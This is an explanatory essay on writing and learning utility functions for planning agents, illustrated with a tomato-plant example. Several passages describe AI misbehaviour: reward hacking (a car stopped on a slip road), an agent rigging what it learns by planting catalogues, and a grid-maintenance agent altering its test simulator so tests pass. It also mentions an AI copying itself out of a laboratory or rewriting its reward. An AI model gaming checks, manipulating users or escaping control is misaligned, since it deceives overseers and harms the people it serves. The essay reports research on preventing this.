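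High scores didn't always mean good behavior. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether each agent had completed its task. Their ratings correlated at 0.78 with the benchmark scores for simple robot-arm tasks, but only at 0.36 for assisting patients and 0.26 for the humanoid. Nine agents scored at least 75% on the humanoid's walking and crawling tasks, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To rule out a quirk of training, the researchers hand-wrote two simple programs, which hopped backwards or rocked in place and scored about as well.

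An agent that scratched a patient's itch scored well even though it pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard for a person or a model to judge from a video. The vision-language model also rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the relevant result. The researchers discovered this only when they watched the clips themselves.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses comparisons of histories to set the weights in the first place. Language models list the features that might matter and write code to measure them. A program then invents histories by choosing a random total for each feature within a plausible range, and asks for a preference between two of them. It picks pairs that differ in at most two features and would best narrow down the weights. For the plant, it might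 compare two harvests and five days of flowers with two harvests and 15 days of flowers. A household that cares only about tomatoes would call this a tie, so the flowers would get a weight of zero.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on pandemic rules, insulin doses and motorway traffic. In one insulin test, a language model wrote a reward function directly from a realistic description of the goal, and the function's trajectory alignment coefficient with the true one was 0.27. When a language model used the same description to judge invented histories instead, the coefficient was 0.85. The new method was better in most tests, though not for one of the two traffic goals. The researchers haven't tried it with human judges, who may struggle to compare histories that couldn't happen, such as four harvests without a single flower.

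### Histories nobody thinks of

Randomly generated histories extend the check to cases a designer wouldn't imagine, but they vary only in features that a person or language model has listed. If neither lists the price of a shop-bought plant, no pair of histories will differ in price.

A large number of comparisons doesn't guarantee good coverage. Muslimani and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen histories gave nearly the same coefficients as 1,200. But a small sample can represent a large one well even if both leave out the same kind of behavior. Muslimani and colleagues warn that histories from a limited range of situations can hide faults in other situations, and they suggest collecting histories from agents trained with different reward functions.

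A planner searches for the history with the highest score. Suppose that one history in a million is terrible for the household but gets the highest score. A random sample of 1,000 histories has a 99.9% chance of missing it, while a planner that searches thoroughly will choose it every time. The planner's highest-scoring plans are therefore among the most useful histories to judge by hand.

The designer can also check the reward function in new environments. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) tests a program that proposes them. The program helped designers more than choosing environments at random or picking those that looked difficult, and some of the most useful environments had looked easy.

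These methods help only in situations that the available models can represent. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating reward functions for driving apart from the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. It adds that checking by hand whether a function encourages unwanted behavior is impractical in a setting as complex as traffic.

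In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a designer, Alice, writes a reward function that depends on a robot's terrain detector. The robot later comes across lava, which Alice never considered. The detector returns a meaningless output, the function gives the lava an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into it. Alice couldn't have ranked a history containing lava beforehand, and running a planner wouldn't have produced one if its world model contained no lava.

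## Adding learned utilities to written ones

Alice's function gave lava an arbitrary value because she had never thought about lava. A program that learns from data can fill some of these gaps, and its results can enter the planner's calculation in three places:

- A critic estimates how much written utility will follow from a state. For the plant, it predicts harvests.
- A learned term sits in the sum beside the written ones and scores something that the designer can't describe in code, such as how good a tomato looks.
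- A belief about the utility function replaces the single written function with several candidates and a probability for each. The planner might think it 70% likely that the household wants tomatoes and 30% likely that it wants flowers.

### A fixed cost and a trained critic

LeCun's planner, whose modules appeared earlier, has a critic. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, works with costs instead of utilities, so the planner looks for the lowest total. The cost of a state $s$ is

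$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,IC_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,TC_j(s).$$

The $IC_i$ are intrinsic costs, which the designer builds in. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force, a low battery and the pain of people nearby, and Meta AI adds violations of hard-coded rules. LeCun wants these terms to be impossible to change, whether by training or from outside, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". The $TC_j$ are trainable costs, which together make up the critic. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals at different times.

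To train the critic, the agent stores each state with its time and intrinsic cost. A training program later retrieves a state $s_\tau$ and the intrinsic cost $IC$ recorded $\delta$ later, and adjusts the critic $TC$ to reduce the squared error $\lVert IC(s_{\tau+\delta})-TC(s_\tau)\rVert^2$. LeCun calls this the simple version and mentions that a critic could also predict the discounted total of future costs. The stored states can include ones the agent imagined while planning, so errors in the world model can affect what the critic learns. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) compares changes in the critic to the influence of culture, norms and other people, which would make the intrinsic costs similar to innate drives.

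LeCun's formula for the total cost of a plan adds $C(s)$, which includes the critic's estimate, at every predicted step. If the critic predicts all future utility, the planner counts the same harvest repeatedly. With exact values for the plant, the result is the faulty function from earlier that used state values as daily utility, and a planner that looks two or more days ahead would stop harvesting. Continued training might lower the estimate for Flower because no harvests follow, but adding the critic's estimate only once, at the end of the plan, avoids the problem. LeCun describes his paper as a vision and not a technical specification, so the formula may be shorthand.

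The adjustable weights also weaken the promise of immutability. If the configurator sets a weight to zero, the designer's term stays unchanged in memory but no longer affects any decision. A designer who checks the exchange rates between terms would have to check them for every setting the configurator might choose.

### Task objectives and guardrails

In *World Models*, the slides for a lecture at Brown University on 1 April, LeCun (2026) divides the utility function into a task objective, which measures whether a plan accomplishes the job, and guardrail objectives, which "implement safety constraints". The diagram for multi-step plans shows the guardrail costs more than once and the task cost only once, which suggests that the planner checks the guardrails throughout the plan and the task at the end. LeCun recommends reinforcement learning only for adjusting the world model or the critic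 when a plan doesn't produce the predicted result.

LeCun says that this design makes systems controllable. LeCun (2024) listed "controllable & safe" systems among his aims and added "By design, not by fine-tuning." *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (Brown University, 2026) reports his argument that it might be dangerous to let a system act if it can't predict the consequences. The Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026) reports in *图灵奖得主杨立昆* that, in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he blamed recent security incidents involving AI agents on flaws in existing safeguards and said that better architecture and safety engineering could control the risks.

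Unlike a trained policy, a planner responds to a changed utility function at its next decision. But however easy the function is to change, the designer still has to work out what to put in it. For example, a designer can add a guardrail against buying plants from the shop only if someone has thought of that possibility.

The slides describe guardrails both as constraints and as costs, and the choice can change what the planner does. Over four days, buying two plants scored 16 and tending scored 9.6. A guardrail cost of 3 per purchase lowers the 16 to 10, so the planner still buys. The cost must exceed 3.2 per purchase to stop it, and a larger fruit delivery would raise that threshold. A constraint would rule out the purchases regardless of their score.

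### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows what to write in the fixed part. He begins with hunger, pain and curiosity, three of LeCun's suggestions. If hunger is a cost that rises as the battery runs down, an agent that expects people may refuse to recharge it has a reason to gain control of its power supply. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. Byrnes thinks removing all three wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn anything, and even the goal of designing a better solar cell makes resources and continued operation useful.

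LeCun also suggests social drives, such as finding praise rewarding and human pain unpleasant. His paper mentions these only briefly, so Byrnes tries to work out how an engineer could build them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, including whether anyone nearby is joyful and whether anyone is in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and add it to the intrinsic costs. Byrnes then imagines an AI that straps people into beds and gives them endless morphine and heroin until they thank it for continuing. The scene has company, praise and apparent joy, and no pain, so the network might give it a perfect score.

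Such a network is immutable once frozen, but it's still a learned term because no designer wrote down which features of a frame it responds to. Byrnes points out that the network has to rate scenes unlike those people labelled, and the critic has to predict costs for plans unlike those the agent has tried. Searching for high-scoring plans makes errors by either one more likely to matter. In one of his examples, an AI edits a film of happy people and discovers that certain textures produce absurdly high ratings.

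Byrnes admits he is guessing at details and that LeCun may have meant something else. He also thinks a good intrinsic cost is possible, since most people have some innate concern for others. He guesses that the human equivalent would take hundreds or perhaps low thousands of lines of pseudocode, but says nobody knows what those lines are.

LeCun's position concerns where a system keeps its objectives, and Byrnes's concerns what those objectives should be, so the two conflict less than they appear to. LeCun's claim is strongest for a machine whose dangers a designer can measure, such as a robot arm with limits on force and speed. An agent that can do research or start a business would need a guardrail that detects unfamiliar forms of harm to people, and LeCun doesn't explain how to write one in his paper or slides.

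### When the critic overrules the written utility

A planner that relies on a critic can reject a plan that scores well on the written function. Byrnes gives the example of a person who avoids an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. He treats the brain's innate drives as the written reward function and the person's learned sense of what is good or bad as the critic. Taking the drug would score well on the reward function, but the critic gives the plan a low score, so the person doesn't take it. Some people go further and change the reward itself, as when a person with a drinking problem takes disulfiram, a medicine that makes alcohol unpleasant.

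Addiction also brings withdrawal and illness, so a critic that correctly predicts the total reward might reject the drug for that reason alone. A critic that rejects the drug diverges from the reward function only if taking it would yield more reward in the long run, as it might for somebody with a safe and endless supply. Most of us are glad when a person refuses even then. Byrnes asks readers to take the position of the programmer who wrote the reward function. That programmer would find it hard to predict an agent that edits the function to match its own learned preferences.

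Training corrects a critic only after the agent has acted. Suppose the plant's keeper buys a strong new fertiliser. In the critic's training data, bigger plants always gave more fruit, so it estimates a value of 30 for the enormous plant the model predicts. The planner applies the fertiliser, and the plant dies. The critic then learns to give such plants a low value, but too late to save this one. Byrnes has the same concern about an AI that plans to copy itself out of a laboratory or rewrite its reward function, since an update afterwards would come too late.

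The risk depends on how much of a plan's score comes from the critic. In Byrnes's account, the critic judges the plan as a whole. A planner that uses written utilities for each step and a critic only for the last state can still make the fertiliser mistake. But a written penalty for a dead plant would prevent it if the model predicted the death within the planner's horizon.

### Learning a utility from people's choices

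LeCun's paper also mentions obtaining part of the critic by watching experts and inferring an objective that their behavior seems to optimise. Such a module no longer predicts the written cost, so it belongs among the learned terms. Learned terms are useful when people can recognise a good result but can't define it. For example, a household may have no formula for an attractive tomato plant but find it easy to say which of two looks better.

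In a common method, which Christiano and colleagues applied to deep reinforcement learning in 2017, a person watches two short clips of behavior, $h$ and $h'$, and picks the better one. The training program assumes that the person adds up a reward for each state in a clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total. The probability of choosing $h$ is then

$$\tilde p(h,h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_t \hat r(s_t)-\sum_t \hat r(s'_t)\Big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

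The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in total score into a probability, so equal totals give 50% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The program looks for the reward function $\hat r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers what happens if people also think about what will come after the clip. In its model, the person adds up the rewards $r$ of all the states before the last one, then adds the value $V_*$ of the last state:

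$$p_*(h,h')=\sigma\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t)+V_*(s_T)-\sum_{t=0}^{T'-1} r(s'_t)-V_*(s'_{T'})\Big).$$

The shortest possible clips show a single step. If two such clips start from the same state and end in $s_1$ and $s_1'$, the starting state's reward appears in both totals and cancels. The person's choices then depend on $V_*(s_1)-V_*(s_1')$, while the program models them as depending on $\hat r(s_1)-\hat r(s_1')$. With enough data, the program can match the choices only by making these differences equal, so it learns the value of each state and labels it reward.

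By Theorem 2, $\hat r$ equals $V_*$ plus a constant if the program has unlimited comparisons, each comparison is between two steps from the same state, and the comparisons link every state to every other, directly or through a chain. The theorem also assumes that people choose according to the model and judge the values correctly.

Suppose the household cares only about tomatoes, so its reward is 10 for Fruit and 0 for everything else. Tending every day yields an average of 2 a day. If we set the value of G1 to 0, then G2, G3, Flower and Fruit have values of 2, 4, 6 and 8. (Unlike the leaf values given earlier, these include the 10 for reaching Fruit. They leave out the penalty for tending.) In each state, a program asks the household whether it prefers the result of tending or of waiting, and from the answers it learns rewards of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Suppose a planner receives the learned reward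 for the plant's current state every day, minus the written penalty of 0.1 when it tends. It gets 6 a day for keeping the plant in Flower and an average of 3.92 a day for the full cycle, so with a long horizon it never harvests, even though the household answered every question truthfully.

Theorem 3 applies the same learning method to the three-state example from earlier, with its common state, instrumental goal and terminal goal. The agent that maximises the learned reward does as badly as possible whenever

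$$M>\frac{1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2}{1-\epsilon^2},$$

where $M$ is the reward of the terminal goal and $\epsilon$ is the chance of getting out of the common state. At $\epsilon=1/15$, any $M$ above about 1.08 is enough. At $M=20$, the method learns rewards of about 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal then earns 16.8 a step by the learned function, compared with about 2.1 for moving on, but its true reward is −1 a step. The limits are much milder than those of the theorem on slight conflation, because here the program has learned pure value.

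Marklund and colleagues say that longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value, and warn that even a small share of value can be harmful. One remedy is to use clips that end in the same state. Under the choice model, the final values then cancel, and the person's choice depends only on what happened in the clips. For example, a designer could show the household two complete seasons that both end with somebody throwing the plant away.

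Alternatively, if the learned numbers are known to be values, a program can use a world model to convert them back into rewards. The reward of a state is its value, minus the value of the state that follows under the best action, plus the average reward. For Flower this gives $6-8+2=0$, and for Fruit it gives $8-0+2=10$. The calculation fails if the household has false beliefs about gardening, because its choices then reflect values that don't match the world model.

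Marklund and colleagues cite evidence that human feedback often reflects how good an action was compared with the best one available, which is called its advantage. If a program uses exact advantages as rewards, the best policy stays the same. But Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in several tasks when the learned function only approximated the advantage. One reason is that the best action always has an advantage of zero, so if an error raises the estimate for a repeatable step to 0.01, an agent can gain by repeating that step forever and never finishing the task.

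Learned rewards can also be wrong for simpler reasons. In the computer game Private Eye, an agent with a learned reward function kept moving left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, sometimes jumping toward the suspect and missing. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the function rewarded nearly catching the suspect, and they treat this as a different error from confusing reward with value.

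### Treating the utility function as unknown

A learned term still gives the planner one number for each state, with no indication of how reliable that number is. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey proposed an agent that keeps several possible utility functions and updates their probabilities as it gathers evidence. At step $k$ it chooses

$$a_k^*=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_h P(h\mid h_{<k},a_k)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h).$$

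Here $h_{<k}$ is the history so far and $h$ is a complete history that might result. For each such history, the agent averages the scores of the candidate functions $U$, weighted by how probable each one would be given everything in that history. The weights therefore depend on evidence the agent hasn't seen yet, which gives it a reason to look for evidence.

Suppose the household is equally likely to want tomatoes or flowers. Over the next few days, growing tomatoes is worth 9.6 if the household wants tomatoes, growing flowers is worth 8 if it wants flowers, and growing the wrong one is worth nothing. If the planner doesn't ask which the household wants, its best choice is tomatoes, with an expected utility of 4.8. If asking reduces utility by 0.1, the planner expects $(9.6+8)/2-0.1=8.7$ from asking first, so it asks.

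Dewey's formula requires the designer to supply $P(U\mid h)$, which means listing the candidate utility functions and specifying how each piece of evidence changes their probabilities. If every candidate ignores the price of shop-bought plants, the planner will ignore it too, whatever the evidence. And if the planner treats silence as approval, it will wrongly infer approval from the silence of a household on holiday.

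#### Using the written function as evidence

Inverse reward design, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, draws its evidence from the utility function that the designer wrote. The method assumes that the designer had a particular test environment $\tilde M$ in mind and chose a function that produces good behavior there. Describe a history $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the amount of each terrain crossed. If $w^*$ stands for the true weights on those features, the probability that the designer writes the weights $\tilde w$ is

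$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto \exp\Big(\beta\;\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big),$$

where $\pi(\tilde w,\tilde M)$ is the behavior that the written weights produce in the test environment, and a larger $\beta$ means a more reliable designer. The planner then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each possible set of true weights is. Any weights that would approve of the behavior in the test environment remain plausible, even if they disagree about things that the environment didn't contain.

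Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a small grid world called Lavaland. As in Alice's case, the designer's environment contained no lava. In the new environment, the planner drew several sets of weights from its belief and scored each route by the worst result among them. It entered the lava much less often than a planner that took the written function literally. In a harder version, the planner received simulated sensor readings instead of the terrain type.

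The same reasoning would help with the shop. The designer tested the function when the planner could only tend or wait, so the test didn't cover purchases. If the planner allows a purchase to be worth anything from −7 to 8, it scores two purchases at −14 in the worst case and tends the plant instead. It would avoid a harmless new watering can for the same reason. A planner that always assumes the worst avoids good surprises along with bad ones, so someone has to specify which new things are safe. The planner also needs "purchase" among its features, since it can't represent uncertainty about the weight of a feature it lacks.

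#### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and an AI assistant act in the same environment and share one utility function, which only the person knows. The assistant learns about the function from the person's actions. Since it expects to learn more, it may wait, ask, or begin with work that is useful under every plausible function.

These games are hard to solve because the assistant has to plan over both the world and its own future beliefs. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person in a building game based on Minecraft, without knowing which of more than $10^{400}$ possible goals the person had. Their program extends AlphaZero with a neural network that predicts the person's next actions and the rewards of possible states, and a search uses both predictions to choose where to help. The assistant did better than ones trained by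 imitation or by reinforcement learning without planning, and in a study with people it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed to finish a building.

This is good evidence that a planner can act usefully while unsure of its goal. But every goal in the game is an arrangement of blocks, so the researchers could describe every possible utility function in advance. The assistant also depends on its model of how people build. If that model treated scaffolding as part of the finished house, the assistant would help put up scaffolding and leave it there, which is another form of confusing means with ends.

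### Agents that steer what they learn

An agent that learns its utility function while acting can sometimes influence what it learns. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020), Armstrong and colleagues found that such an agent may steer its learning toward a function that is easy to satisfy, refuse to learn, or choose actions that are worse by every function it is considering.

A small example produces the last result. Suppose the planner will adopt whichever function the household names at the end of the week. Left alone, the household will ask for tomatoes. A week of ordinary tending scores 9.6 by the tomato function and would score 15 by the flower function. The planner can leave flower catalogues around the house until the household says that it wants flowers, which lowers the score by 0.1. The table gives the scores.

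| Plan | By the tomato function | By the flower function | By the function it will have learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tend | 9.6 | 15 | 9.6 |
| Tend and leave out catalogues | 9.5 | 14.9 | 14.9 |

Leaving out catalogues is 0.1 worse whichever utility function is right, but a planner that scores each plan by the function it will have learned still chooses to leave them out.

Armstrong and colleagues define two properties that guard against this. A learning process is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected result of the learning. It is uninfluenceable if the agent learns about a fact in its environment that its actions don't determine, such as what the household wanted before the planner arrived. They prove that every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, and that the reverse holds if the set of possible environments is rich enough.

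With an uninfluenceable process, the catalogues would be useless, because the planner would know that it had caused the household's answer and could learn nothing from it about what the household originally wanted. Dewey's formula allows both kinds of process, which differ only in how the designer defines $P(U\mid h)$. Choosing the fact to learn about is also hard, because people's wishes change, and a planner that learns only what the household wanted last year will ignore a genuine change of mind.

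### Letting users choose the signals

In the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton propose that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions rather than from human text. The agents' rewards would come from measurements of the world, which Silver and Sutton call grounded signals. An agent that helps someone get fit might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. A neural network trained on the user's feedback would select and combine the signals. TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025) describes the agent adding and dropping measures as the user's goals change.

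The proposal has two levels, with the user's satisfaction as the goal at the upper level and the combined signals as the agent's goal at the lower one. This could let a small amount of feedback direct a lot of learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton think it could also improve safety, because feedback can refine a poor reward function. In their essay's example of an agent that makes paper clips, people would show concern long before the factory had used up the Earth's resources, and the system could then change the function.

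*Experience Is More Than Reward*, a personal blog post, objects that the essay doesn't explain how the process would work, including which signal should prevail when two conflict. Byrnes's reply, *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, goes further. It argues that a sophisticated way of choosing a reward function doesn't help if every function the network can produce would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously. He calls a space of such functions with a hundred adjustable parameters a "100-dimensional snake pit". In his view, researchers first need a set of possible functions that includes some good ones.

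Byrnes's argument depends on his claim that every function in the space is bad. He makes that claim about very capable agents that could deceive people or escape their control, and it is much less plausible for a fitness assistant with few powers. If the assistant rewards steps too heavily and the user's knees start to hurt, the user can complain, and nothing irreversible has happened.

Even modest agents face the earlier problems. Suppose a planner tracks the number of flowers, the weight of fruit and the litres of water used, and a network learns from these signals and the household's evening satisfaction ratings. The household is pleased to see flowers because it expects tomatoes, so the network learns to reward flowers. An agent that can predict the ratings may also find that sending reassuring messages raises them with less effort than growing fruit. Feedback works best when users can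 see the results that matter, the agent can't easily influence their judgment, and there is time to undo mistakes.

### Comparing the three uses of learning

Mistakes in a critic are the easiest to find, because the designer can compare its predictions with the written utility that followed. There is no written standard for a learned term, so the designer can only check it against more human judgments, which may contain the same confusion. The planner can at least use a belief about the utility function to decide when to be cautious, but if the designer has misdescribed how people's words and actions relate to what they want, more evidence can make the planner confident in the wrong utility function.

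| Use of learning | What the designer has to supply | Typical failure | The plant's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | A correct written function, and experience of states like those in future plans | Misjudges unfamiliar plans, and training corrects it only afterwards | Overrates the plant after a dose of new fertiliser |
| Learned term | Human judgments, and a correct account of what people were judging | Rewards means as if they were ends, or overrates cases unlike its data | Keeps the plant in flower because the household looked forward to fruit |
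| Belief about the function | A set of candidates that includes a good one, and a model of how evidence relates to them | Ignores possibilities outside the set, misreads evidence or steers it | Leaves out catalogues until the household asks for flowers |

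## Deciding how hard the planner may search

A mistake in the utility function does harm only when the planner finds a plan that scores higher because of it. This holds for hand-written weights, learned terms and critics. The chance of finding such a plan depends on how many plans the planner compares and where it looks for them, and the designer can control both.

### More search finds larger errors

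Suppose a planner compares ten equally good plans, and each plan's score contains a random error drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the highest score, which is the one with the largest positive error, so the winning score is on average 1.54 too high. With 1,000 plans it is 3.24 too high, and with a million it is 4.86 too high.

If the plans differ in quality, more search still helps as long as the errors follow this pattern. When the true values vary as much as the errors do, the highest-scoring of ten plans is actually 1.09 better than average, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 is 2.29 better.

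Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose the true values again follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores are exact except for one plan in 10,000. That plan exploits a loophole, so it scores 100 although its true value is −50.

| Plans compared | Chance that they include a loophole | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.0 |
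| 1,000 | 9.5% | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −30 |

The utility function is the same in every row. A designer who tested the planner with 100 candidates would usually see good results, but a faster computer that let the planner search many more candidates would ruin them. These figures assume the planner draws plans at random. The cross-entropy method moves its later candidates toward high scores, so it can reach a loophole much sooner if plans similar to the loophole also score well.

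Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt looked for this pattern in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote faulty reward functions by hand, trained agents of varying capability on them, and checked the results against the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, report that optimising the faulty function lowered the true reward in five of the nine settings. Sometimes both rewards rose together until the true one suddenly collapsed.

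In one of the settings, a program controlled a car that had to merge onto a busy motorway. The true objective was a short average journey time, but the function rewarded a high average speed. Agents with small neural networks merged. Agents with larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slowed the other traffic. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never arrived. These are old experiments with small agents, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the agents' size. A weak agent that hasn't found the loophole behaves the same as an agent with a correct function.

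### Functions that no amount of search can spoil

A designer might hope to write a function so close to the true objective that extra search could never hurt. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected return under one and lowers it under the other. Otherwise the functions are unhackable, and any change that raises the expected return under the written function leaves it at least as high under the true one.

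In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A function that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. A function that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms.

Small differences in the weights can matter too. Suppose the function gives 1 for every room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. The function and the owner's values are then unhackable with respect to each other. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom together, which are worth 2.5, and the function ranks these the other way round.

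Such safe simplifications disappear once the agent may choose at random between policies. Suppose two functions agree on the best and worst policies, and a third policy falls in between. By the true function, the third policy is as good as a lottery with a 60% chance of the best policy and a 40% chance of the worst. By the written function, it is as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst. A lottery with a 65% chance of the best is then better than the third policy by the true function but worse by the written one, so the two functions are hackable. The pair is unhackable only if both functions place each policy at the same point between the worst and the best, which means they rank all policies in the same order.

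This argument covers agents that can pick a policy at random and then stick to it. Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for the set of all policies that choose randomly at each step. The only exceptions are two functions that rank all policies in the same order and a function that gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't avoid the problem. For a finite list of policies, useful unhackable pairs of functions always exist, but a designer has to check them against that list.

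A planner may exploit a hackable utility function, but it won't necessarily do so. A flower bonus of 0.01 makes the plant's function hackable because a plant that flowers for long enough and then dies scores higher than one that nobody ever tended. Yet the planner with horizon 6 still harvests on time. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of hackability is conservative, and they leave open when a hackable function is safe under limited optimisation.

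*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how closely a utility function must match human values in a test for the test to rule out disaster. In its example, an agent controls two railway switches, which have four possible settings. People value the best setting at 0.9 and the one that makes two trains crash at 0. A utility function that matches human values exactly for the other three settings but gives the crash 1.0 is right in 75% of cases, yet a strong optimiser will choose the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so a single such error in a million is enough to cause disaster.

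Cross and colleagues prove that, in a world that varies continuously, no test of average agreement can exclude such functions. They take the true function and add a thin spike at the worst state. The spike covers so little of the world that random testing will almost certainly miss it, but the agent ends up there as its optimising power grows. They point out that this function is unnatural and that the proof doesn't show how likely training is to produce one.

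A more ordinary error is to write a utility function that includes everything people care about but weighs it wrongly. For example, a restaurant agent might value both the number of meals served and the customers' satisfaction. If the function gives satisfaction too little weight, the agent's best plan can be to serve as many meals as possible and give up on satisfaction.

### The argument that capable planners end in catastrophe

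Proving that bad functions exist doesn't show that a designer will write one. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) try to close this gap by counting the information a safe function needs.

In the model, an agent selects a policy and the environment produces an outcome, with probabilities that depend on the policy. The true reward $r^*$ gives each outcome a number between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a written reward $\hat r$, also a function of outcomes alone, before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected written reward. An outcome can be a whole history of observations, so the model covers utility functions that score histories, but not ones that score the agent's actions directly.

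The model has two baselines:

- The contemporary value, $V_0$, is the most that a policy can be expected to achieve if nobody used any knowledge of the environment or the true reward to choose it. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
- The primordial value, $\bar V$, is the most that a perfectly informed agent can be expected to achieve when its reward function has nothing to do with what people want. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of an untrained network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

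The argument concerns settings where the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ that the analyst sets between these values. The threshold must be at least $\bar V+\bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises an unrelated function.

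Let $p$ be the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. If the agent's expected performance is at or above the threshold, then the written reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the true one:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{p}\left[V^\dagger\log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{b}+(1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-b}\right],\qquad b=\bar V+\bar\sigma/2.$$

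A simple case from the paper illustrates the two factors. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, and the outcomes fall into 100 groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will take whichever outcome in that group has the highest written reward. The designer doesn't know which group will be attainable, so the function has to put a safe outcome at the top of every group. Singling out a one-in-1,000 outcome takes about 10 bits, so a function that is always safe needs about 1,000 bits. If the designer is willing to get a safe outcome only half the time, the formula gives about 4 bits per group, or 400 in all.

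The paper's practical example is a coding agent that maintains the software of a power grid. Its utility function depends on the number of power cuts and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts happen when a sensor reading crosses a limit and part of the grid shuts down for protection, so the agent relaxes the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass, leaving the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because it would struggle to get even one code change accepted.

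Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for such an agent might take terabytes, and that a safe function would need to cover millions or billions of outcomes. They conclude that nobody could supply that much information.

#### Testing the assumptions

The estimate of terabytes uses the length of a complete description, but the formula requires only enough bits to single out some safe outcome. That number depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one in 1,000 were safe and $p$ were one in a billion, a threshold of one half would require about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is roughly the text of a thousand books, which is large but not astronomical. The conclusion therefore depends on safe outcomes being extraordinarily rare among all conceivable ones. That may be true of complete software logs, most of which would be gibberish, but the paper doesn't measure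 how rare they are.

The theorem also assumes that knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. But a designer who knows that one kitchen flood is bad can infer that the next one is too. A second theorem allows for this by sorting outcomes into classes with the same reward and replacing $p$ with the probability of reaching a class. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. But the bound uses the class that is easiest to reach. If an agent could reach the class "life goes on much as before" in almost any environment, $p$ would be close to 1 and the first factor would vanish.

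The model rules out this escape by assuming that, once the true reward is fixed, the written reward doesn't depend on any facts about the environment. It also assumes that the set of attainable results is independent of what people value. Real designers know a great deal about both the environment and what people value. They know that leaving the grid's software alone keeps the lights on, and that the present state of the world is fairly good because people have worked on it. A defender of the theorem could build this knowledge into the starting probabilities and apply the argument to what the designer still doesn't know. The remaining uncertainty and the number of bits might then be much smaller.

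Fixing the function in advance may be the most important assumption. In the case with 100 groups, if the agent first reports which group is attainable and the designer then writes the function, ten bits are enough instead of 1,000, because the other 99 contingencies no longer matter. Marklund and colleagues recognise this and name continual learning of preferences as a promising alternative. The agent could learn from corrections the designer makes while watching it, from asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and from evidence in its surroundings. This helps only if the corrections arrive before an irreversible action and the agent doesn't steer what it learns.

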